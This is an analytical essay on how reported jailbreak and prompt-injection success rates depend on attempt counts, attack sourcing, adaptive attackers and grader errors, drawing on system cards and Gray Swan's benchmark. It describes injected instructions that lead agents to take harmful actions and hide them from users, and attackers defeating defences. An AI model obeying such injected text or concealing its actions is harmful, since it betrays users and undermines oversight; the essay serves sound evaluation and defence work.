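In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak that varies the settings controlling how a model picks its words. On a version of Llama 2, which Meta released that year, they reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established automated method. However, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the older method got a single response per goal.

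As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 tries works, and 0.31 how often one try works. These are different quantities, like the two-year and three-year survival rates in their medical example. The older method did go through 500 rounds of automated refinement before its single response, and a count of responses leaves out that effort. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have taken 392 of the 500 intermediate versions and checked whether any of them worked.

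They also reran part of the experiment, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. With 49 tries, the success rate rose as the settings made the responses more random. As in the table, more randomness lowered the odds of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. The average stayed about the same, but the small chances added up over 49 tries.

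The simplest attack is to ask the same question again. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 160 unaltered requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In that earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, with a margin of 4 points and about the same number of tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%.

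The 83% and 88% come from different graders, so the small gap between them means little. Both rates also include requests that were never harmful. Still, anyone who claims that an elaborate method works with 50 tries should first show that it beats making the plain request 50 times. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so these rates don't show how current models would perform, but repeated tries can raise the success rate against any model whose responses vary.

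Tries can also add up across different attacks. Suppose there are ten goals, attack A works on one of them, and attack B works on a different one. The best single attack then has a success rate of 10%, but the rate is 20% if a goal counts as reached when either attack works. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both calculations.

OpenAI's test of jailbreaks spread over several messages accounts well for the number of attempts. It plots the model's success against the attacker's budget, and with a budget of *n* attempts the model succeeds only if it withstands all *n*. OpenAI's internal results for prompt injection are harder to interpret because they give an average per query. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.23%. If Astra's 0.21% failure rate were the same for every target and the queries were independent, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding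 at least once in 15 queries and a 34% chance in 200. If the failures were concentrated in a few weak spots, the chance against a typical target would be much lower.

### Attempts and scenarios for Claude Fable 5.1

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how unevenly failures can be distributed. In one test, Anthropic measured prompt injection against models doing coding tasks. Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without the extra probes that scan incoming material for injected instructions, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

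If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success in every scenario, the chance that a given scenario would withstand 200 attempts would be (1 − 0.0926)^200, or about four in a billion. Shade would almost certainly have broken all 40. Nine scenarios held, so the success rate must have varied a great deal between scenarios. In the 31 that broke, about 12% of attempts succeeded on average. The other nine may be safe, but 200 failures in a row are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

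Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often on the same test, in 2.68% of attempts and 27 of 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore looks about three and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 5 if we count attempts, but only slightly more vulnerable if we count scenarios.

Whether the success rate per attempt or the chance that any attempt succeeds is the better measure depends on the attacker. Someone who plants the same instruction in a thousand inboxes gets roughly one attempt per victim, so the rate per attempt indicates how many victims to expect. An attacker targeting one particular company may keep trying, and would care more about whether any attempt works. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection, so allowing 200 attempts with no risk of detection is generous to the attacker.

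In the card's computer-use test, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 by number of successful attempts but worse by number of scenarios with a success. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, while five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, which is reasonable with so few successes, and a difference of one scenario deserves no more weight.

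### How Gray Swan built its benchmark

OpenAI and Anthropic also both report results on a benchmark that Gray Swan builds from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier edition of the benchmark. The research team includes staff from Gray Swan, several of the developers whose models it tested, and government AI institutes in Britain and America.

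In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary task, such as sorting emails, and let the attacker write part of something the model would read. Attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to trigger. They got only one turn per conversation, so they couldn't adjust to the model's response, but they could start again as often as they liked.

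In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and kept it out of its final message to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, so its attack success rate was 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. An organisation worried about stolen data might not care whether the model mentions the theft afterwards, and for that purpose 16% is the more relevant number.

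The choice of denominator mattered even more. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for grading. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes from 67,634 submissions and 271,588 attempts. They divide successes by attempts, which gives 3.2%, whereas dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. Using attempts is better because people tend to submit the attacks that look promising, but another competition could easily report the higher figure as its success rate.

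The benchmark uses only attacks that worked. Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed them against every model. Success rates were much higher than in the competition, rising from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition rate also includes thousands of clumsy attempts. The ranking changed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in the competition, but Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse on the benchmark, at 53% and 51%.

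Success rates also depend on which model each attack first worked on. Attacks that first worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that first worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5, because so few had worked on it. A benchmark with more attacks from Claude Opus 4.5 would show higher success rates against every other model, and one with more from Qwen3 VL would make the Claude models look even safer.

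The attacks are also less varied than their number suggests. One group of 63 used nearly identical wording and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. If a developer happens to train its model to resist that wording, dozens of attacks fail together. An attack that succeeded once doesn't always succeed again, even on the same model.

Gray Swan has since updated the benchmark. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked across many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not attacked, so this version measures how well attacks on other models carry over to a new one. It would miss a weakness that only Fable 5.1 has.

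For Fable 5.1, the estimated chance that an attack succeeds is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. This rise is about what the formula for independent attempts predicts, since five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs (0.07%), and 15 independent attempts at that rate give a 1.05% chance of success. For Opus 5, the chance is 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% with 15. If the chance were 0.4% in every scenario, 15 attempts would give almost 6%, so the lower figure suggests that Opus 5's failures cluster in certain scenarios.

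Fable 5.1's success rate of 1.0% compares with the 8.5% that OpenAI reports for Astra, also with 15 attempts. The two tests are similar, since OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks from the same series of competitions. But Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, while it tested Fable 5.1 with general blocking classifiers and without the protections specific to prompt injection. A handful of extra attacks can't explain such a large gap, so Fable 5.1 is probably harder to fool with this kind of attack. That doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would do better against people who had studied both products.

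### Why two tests disagree about the same models

Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark and worse on the coding test. On a second version of the coding test, with a stronger attacker, it does better again. These are the results with thinking turned on and the extra probes turned off:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
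| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding test, share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Coding test, scenarios broken in 200 attempts | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Coding test with stronger attacker, share of attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Coding test with stronger attacker, scenarios broken | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Neither the type of task nor the number of attempts explains the difference between the benchmark and the first coding test. The benchmark also has coding scenarios, and Fable 5.1's rate on those was only 0.3% with 15 attempts. The coding test allowed more attempts, but the gap is already present in the rates for single attempts.

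The origin of the attacks is a better explanation. People wrote the benchmark's attacks for other models, and Gray Swan replayed them. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade to attack earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios. Anthropic attributes Fable 5.1's poor result almost entirely to fallback, because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most of the coding requests in its place.

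That older model seems to have been vulnerable to only one of the two kinds of attack. Substitute models also answered some of the benchmark requests, mostly Opus 4.8 in coding scenarios, and attacks succeeded against them in only one of 1,653 runs. In the coding test, 9.77% of the attempts that reached the substitute succeeded. The scenarios were different, so the attacker may not account for the whole difference, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from the benchmark that the substitute was safe.

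The second coding test changed only the attacker. Gray Swan trained the new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, so the first rate was low mostly because the earlier attacker was weaker.

Some comparisons held up better when the attacker changed. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest success rate of the four Claude models against both attackers, at 0.3% and 19.47% with thinking on. A ranking that holds across attackers deserves more trust than one from a single test. Turning thinking off made little difference to Sonnet 5's rate against the first attacker, but roughly doubled it, to 40.30%, against the stronger one.

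Both versions of Shade practised on the scenarios that Anthropic then used for scoring. A real attacker usually can't rehearse against the exact system they will attack, so Anthropic calls the stronger test a stress test and doesn't offer 56.87% as a forecast, which seems fair. That figure estimates the success rate of an attacker with almost every advantage, while the benchmark's 0.1% is an estimate for someone reusing old attacks on a new model. A company choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would need to decide which of these attackers it expects.

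### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and gives every model the same test, but the way developers collect the attacks can favour newer models.

Two models might each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, with no connection between the two sets of failures. If a developer builds a test from attacks that beat the older model, that model will fail every item, while the newer one will fail only 10%. The newer model will then look ten times as robust, even though the two are equally easy to attack.

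OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its own fixed set of jailbreaks. It built the set with automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore "expected". To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker kept out of training. This precaution is useful but doesn't remove the bias in the comparison, because that attacker, too, was aimed at older models.

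OpenAI's multi-message test provides better evidence than the fixed set because its attackers adapt their strategy to each model's answers. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test. Together, the two tests support the claim that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap on the fixed set is not a good measure of how much harder.

Transferred attacks have a similar weakness. For its browser test, Anthropic developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed them against newer models in 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts each. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.09% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of them worked on either model. This shows that the safeguards stop a known set of attacks, but not how well they would hold up against someone trying to get past them, because no attack in the test was designed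 to do that.

Tests of academic defences suggest that the difference can be huge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and spent considerable resources on them, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

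These were research defences, and few real attackers would put in that much effort, so a low rate doesn't necessarily hide a 90% failure rate. Still, a rate near zero on a fixed set is very weak evidence of how a defence would hold up against a determined attacker. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security".

Adaptive tests are harder to compare. If attackers tailor their methods to each model, they may work harder on one than on another, or happen to be better at attacking one company's products. In their competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried to limit this by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Even so, a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and participants could reuse a trick that worked on one model against the next.

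### When the purpose is to find failures

Many red teamers would object that they are trying to find a weakness before someone else does, not to estimate a rate. One working attack is enough for that purpose, because it proves that the failure can happen and gives the developer something to fix. Testers should therefore look where they expect the model to be weakest rather than draw a representative sample.

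Chouldechova and colleagues agree that much red teaming works as a kind of existence proof, and say their conditions apply only when people turn the results into rates and compare them. For example, Trajectory Labs obtained an exploit in four sessions with Fable 5.1. Someone deciding whether the model can contribute to an exploit hardly needs to know whether the success rate per session was 25% or 100%.

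The objection isn't a defense of the figures in system cards, however. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model to date against prompt injection, and Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust on the Gray Swan benchmark. Both claims are comparisons based on rates. Also, although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed search doesn't prove that there is none.

Security specialists might also object to using averages at all, because a defender has to worry about the best attack anyone will find rather than the average over many mostly unsuccessful attempts. This is a reasonable view, and it means that a real test can only give a minimum for the success rate of the best possible attacker under given conditions, because a better attacker might turn up.

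Dziemian and colleagues describe their competition rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, since the participants knew more than real attackers usually would. That bound doesn't account for skill, because someone with the same information and a better method could succeed more often, as the stronger version of Shade did against Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that their absolute rates don't measure how secure a model would be in real use, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly.

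On this view, the two Shade results for Opus 5 are consistent. The first showed that an attacker could succeed in at least 2.68% of attempts on those scenarios, and the second raised that minimum to 90.93%. By the same reasoning, the first test didn't show that Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1 against the best attacker, because a model with a lower minimum can still have a higher true rate.

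## How much does the grader change the figure?

The same attacks on the same model can have very different success rates depending on the grader. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, the attack success rates from two recently published graders differed by about 30% for both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader checks responses against a list of phrases. For the 15 openly harmful prompts in RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues had a program scan the first 600 characters of each response for strong refusal phrases. When they compared this program with their panel of models on other prompts, the two disagreed four times, each time because the program missed a hedged refusal. Phrase matching can also count a response that apologizes and then gives instructions as a refusal.

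A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort responses into safe and unsafe. It can fail on responses unlike those examples, which attacks often produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four specialised safety graders against human labels, using responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip.

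That doesn't mean they get half of all responses wrong, because the researchers saved money by labelling only responses that another automatic grader had already called harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. The study also reports the labels inconsistently. By its counts, people found 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmless, but the percentages beside those counts put the harmful share at 78%. The counts are more plausible, since the study also reports that labels became rarer as harmfulness rose.

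Developers can also have a general-purpose language model judge responses against a written policy. This makes it easy to apply a new definition of harm, but the verdict may change with the wording of the response or the policy.

A panel of several models can outvote one grader's mistake, but not a mistake that most of the graders share. On Weidener and colleagues' panel, all three graders gave different labels in 2% of cases. The researchers say these cases don't affect their refusal rates, because the recorded label was some kind of refusal or non-response in all but one of them. But the panel settled these ties by recording the most restrictive label, and any three different labels on its five-step scale include at least one refusal or non-response. The recorded label therefore doesn't show that the graders agreed the model had refused.

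Human judgments are usually the standard for the other graders, but people are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on which responses were harmful.

### From grader errors to a wrong rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts on attacks. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successful. Adding the correct and incorrect marks gives the rate that the grader will report on average:

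reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two imaginary systems. Attacks succeed half the time against each, and the grader grades 80% of each system's responses correctly. Even so, the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

We can work out the error rates from these numbers. When the true rate is 0.5, the reported rate is half the sum of the TPR and the FPR, so the two add up to 0.92 for the system with the lower reported rate. Accuracy is half the sum of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means the TPR is 0.6 higher than the FPR. The TPR is therefore 0.76 and the FPR 0.16. For the other system, the two add up to 1.20 and again differ by 0.6, which gives a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the grader misses more successful attacks on the first system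 and raises more false alarms about the second.

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of responses that the grader has also scored.

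Real graders make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older model, Claude 2.1, whose unusual safe responses two graders often mistook for harmful ones. Errors can also vary with the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may lead the model to produce confused responses that graders count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

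Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves work, but it can make a comparison worse than no correction at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology exam questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One grader's scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded zero.

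The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between its true positive rate and false positive rate (Youden's J) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this difference, so a small J greatly magnifies any error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler concludes that when a grader is this poor, people should weaken their claims rather than look for a correction that would let them keep those claims.

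### When failures are rare

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, as they are in many system cards. Suppose that 1% of responses are harmful, and that a grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0387

The reported rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged responses are harmless. False positives also accumulate when an attacker counts as successful if any one of many tries works. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one in a set of 100 harmless responses about 95% of the time.

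The correction recovers the 1% only if the estimate of the FPR is very precise. This table shows the corrected rates for the same reported rate when that estimate is slightly wrong.

| Estimated FPR | Corrected failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 4.0% | −0.2% |

A negative failure rate is impossible, so researchers usually replace it with zero. The zero looks reassuring, but it shows only that false alarms could account for every failure the grader reported.

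The margin of error therefore has to include the uncertainty about the grader. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *t*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Here *r* is the reported rate, *t* the corrected rate and *n* the number of test responses. To estimate the grader's error rates, people have labelled *m*₀ responses as harmless and *m*₁ as harmful. With 10,000 test responses and 200 labelled responses of each kind, the 95% margin of error in the example is about ±2.7 percentage points. Treating the error rates as exact would give ±0.4 points, which is far too narrow.

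Almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Testing another 10,000 prompts would barely help, but labelling about 1,800 harmless responses instead of 200 would cut the margin to one point.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar points in different reviews of the same scientific paper. The model's false positive rate (FPR) was 3.2%, based on three errors in 94 labelled pairs. The researchers simulated how much the error rates could vary by chance and included that variation in their intervals. With fewer labels, correcting for the grader's errors can become useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimated FPR for one film catalogue depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

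A grader can also make the failure rate look too low by missing most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents handling customer transactions. If a grader always misses one kind of failure, it will report a rate of 0% for that kind, however common it is. A reader can't set an upper limit on the true rate without checking some responses independently.

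### Why nobody investigates a clean result

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found grader errors in both directions when they tested four small open-weight models on disguised requests, in which lookalike characters replaced some of the letters. Developers use such tests to see whether a model still recognises a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Most such studies use only harmful requests, but Zhang and colleagues also sent harmless ones on matching themes. They sent both sets in plain text as well.

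Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak grader marked 61% to 70% of the responses to harmless plain-text requests as successful attacks, depending on the model. Those runs contained no attacks, so all of these verdicts were wrong. On harmful requests, its reported success rate was within one percentage point of the share of requests the model hadn't refused. The grader was really detecting whether the model had answered. They therefore published no attack success rates and warned that their earlier ones were also unusable.

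Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of disguised harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B refused 91%, so Llama would score better on a test with only harmful requests. But Llama also refused 99% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 30% for Qwen. Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, was therefore 0 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. When the requests were in plain text, the models' J values were almost the same, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen.

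Models sometimes respond to disguised text by copying it back, which the refusal grader wrongly counted as a refusal because the team had instructed it to. When the team tested it on 1,500 bare copies of disguised requests, it classified all of them as refusals. Removing the copied responses barely changed the results for requests disguised with lookalike letters, but the team had to discard several results for other disguises.

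Zhang and colleagues list twelve measurement defects, nearly all from their own testing. Six made models look safer. These included the copied responses, the lack of plain-text refusal rates for comparison in the first weeks of testing, and a check the team adopted but never applied to one set of results. Only the faulty jailbreak grader made the models look more vulnerable. The other five defects concerned missing records or attempts to read the models' internal states.

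They argue that this imbalance arises because a broken safety test tends to report that no attack succeeded. If a bug garbles the attack before it reaches the model, or the program records an unreadable verdict as "no", the count of successes stays at zero, just as it would for a model that resists every attack. Developers hope for that result, so they are unlikely to look for the bug.

The argument is convincing, although one team's list can't show how common such bugs are elsewhere, and the jailbreak grader shows that a large error can also make a model look worse. As a simple precaution, developers can include some responses they already know are harmful. If the test still reports zero successes, something is broken.

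### How well graders agree with people

Studies of grader accuracy usually report agreement with human labels, but raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If two graders each call a random 2% of responses unsafe, they will agree about 96% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

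Some recent studies found close agreement between model graders and people. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in Indian languages, a model grader and native speakers judged whether responses were safe, with a kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. Kappa was lower when they used a finer scale. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model graders and people gave final responses the same severity score, on a scale of 1 to 5, in 86.7% of comparisons. People agreed with each other no more often than that, although the sample had only 80 items.

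Agreement is weaker on some other subjects. In *CAREBench* (2026), which tests responses for risks to children, a panel of three models reached a kappa of only 0.55 with human labels, even after the researchers weighted the models to improve the match. The studies with higher agreement had people and models apply the same written guidelines to the same kind of responses, so they don't show how well a grader will do on a new model or a new attack.

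Graders also seem to judge violence more reliably than professional advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six model graders the same responses in six languages. One set covered violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics, and the other covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. On the advice set, the safety verdicts of Cohere's Command-A matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was only 0.09. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, but only because it gave every response in that set the same verdict.

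When nearly every response gets the same label, a few disagreements can pull alpha close to zero, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge, so a low alpha doesn't prove that a grader is bad. But it does mean the 98.7% is very weak evidence that Command-A can pick out the unsafe responses. Readers need to see how often the grader used each label as well as how often it agreed with itself or with others.

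### Length, style and family

A grader's judgment can also depend on features unrelated to harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, reports that model graders have historically preferred longer responses regardless of their content. It also warns that refusals often look different from helpful answers, so format may affect a grader's judgment. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%.

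The effect of response length on attack success rates is less clear. Chouldechova and colleagues point to earlier research in which reported success rates fell as models wrote longer responses. They think grader errors could plausibly explain this, but the models may also have behaved differently. To find out, someone would have to compare the grader's judgments with people's, separately for short and long responses.

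Many model graders also favour their own answers. A grader might give its own answers higher scores because they are better, so Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program could check. When a response failed a requirement, some graders were over 50% more likely to mark it as passed if they had written the response. On a test of medical conversations, where the requirements were more subjective, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

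Hiding the name of the model that wrote a response does little to stop graders from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight models ranked their own medical answers higher than other models ranked them, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. The graders apparently favor their own writing style even when they don't know who wrote the answer.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes a model's preference for its own output from its preference for the output of other models in its family. The family preference matters for system cards because a developer may use an older model to grade a newer one. If the older model grades its successor leniently, the developer's reported failure rate will be too low, and comparisons with other companies' models will be unfair.

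The evidence from safety tests is less worrying. *CAREBench* used graders from three model families, also tested models from those families, and found no strong sign that individual graders reported lower failure rates for models from their own family. The bias in medical rankings may therefore not carry over to yes-or-no safety verdicts. I would still choose graders from outside the tested companies, as Weidener and colleagues did, because this removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

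### When experts disagree

The error formula assumes that each response has a correct label. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human judgment as the truth and assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. In some areas, though, careful experts disagree about what counts as harm. Clinicians, for example, can disagree about whether a response to someone in distress is harmful.

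Suppose two experts read the same 1,000 responses about drug use. One counts any information about doses as harmful and finds 60 failures. The other accepts advice that makes drug use less dangerous and finds 20. Estimating the grader's errors from the first expert's labels would give a corrected failure rate of about 6%, while using the second expert's labels would give about 2%.

 

Labelling more responses would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the estimates closer together. A majority vote would produce a single number, but that number would depend on which experts the developer invited.

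Some apparent grader errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the responses in the advice set as unsafe because, in its view, a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other graders were more lenient. *A Coin Flip for Safety* told its labellers to judge whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. An expert who counted only usable instructions as harmful would label some of the same responses harmless, which would change the grader's measured false positive rate.

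A grader's high agreement with people can't settle such a dispute. A grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is a reasonable substitute for one more expert, but its labels may only reflect the most common view. Developers can find out how much of the disagreement comes from vague instructions by giving the experts a more precise rule and asking them to label the responses again. If the experts still disagree, developers should publish the failure rate under each interpretation, which in the drug example means both 2% and 6%.

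## Which choices of test, system and comparison change a reported result?

Even with a grader that never made a mistake, a developer could get very different results for the same model. OpenAI ran its tests of simulated office work with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. These are the overall rates of bad outcomes for Astra and for two models of the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra:

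| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the confirmation policy | 3.4% | 18.8% | 13.5% |
| With the confirmation policy | 3.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |

Someone could truthfully say that Astra has 82% fewer bad outcomes than Sol without the policy, or 47% fewer than Terra with it. Users get the policy by default, so the results with it (bottom row) are closer to what they will experience. The results without it (top row) are better evidence of how well each model avoids bad outcomes without a reminder.

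### The version of the system

A single system card often reports results from several configurations. OpenAI ran Astra's main safe-completion tests without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for minors in place. It tested for deception without the standing instructions that discourage deception in its products. It also trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks high-risk, so the model's own refusal rate depends partly on who is asking.

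Testing with safeguards off is useful for measuring a model's underlying capability. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the company's cybersecurity classifiers in its own tests for this reason. The results show what an attacker could do after getting past the classifiers, but not how often an ordinary customer would see the behaviour.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish safety results for both the pre-mitigation model, which refuses nothing, and the post-mitigation model, which has refusal training, filters or both. An attacker may be able to get around these protections by jailbreaking the model, retraining it through a service the developer sells, or stealing it. A high refusal rate is therefore less reassuring if the model could explain how to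 make a chemical weapon without those protections.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) summarizes a comparison of four older models on both knowledge and compliance. The researchers had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%. Both measures are needed to distinguish o1 from the other models, because its knowledge score was in the same range as GPT-4o's and its compliance rate was in the same range as those of the two less knowledgeable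 models.

Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what developers had published about their models, mostly models from 2024. Only OpenAI's system card for o1 gave detailed results both with and without protections. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 with protections but gave no specific refusal rates. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't define the term or report how the protected models did. Meta published one sentence about chemical and biological weapons and didn't make clear which version of Llama 3.1 it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety tests for V3. Outside evaluators mostly tested protected models, possibly because they couldn't get access to unprotected ones.

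That survey is now dated, and it depended on what the companies chose to publish. Practice has moved towards the paper's recommendation in some places. AISI now gets access to OpenAI models with the classifiers off, and OpenAI's table of office tasks gives results with and without one protective measure. OpenAI also tested Astra with and without a safeguard that carries safety signals over from earlier conversations, using ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence.

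Some tested systems fit neither of the paper's two categories, the unprotected model and the finished product. When OpenAI tests Astra "without safeguards", it usually means that the external filters are off but the model still has its refusal training. The wording in cards can hide this. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 and in another as having "no safeguards". It also describes a separate "helpful-only" version of the model as having none. A reader who sees "no safeguards" beside a figure needs to find out which system produced it. Bowen and colleagues found the same problem at Meta, where models tested "without guardrails" still refused requests.

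Publishing everything about an unprotected model could help attackers choose a target. Bowen and colleagues accept that security may justify withholding some details. They suggest that developers at least tell the public whether a model crossed a stated threshold, and give governments the full results.

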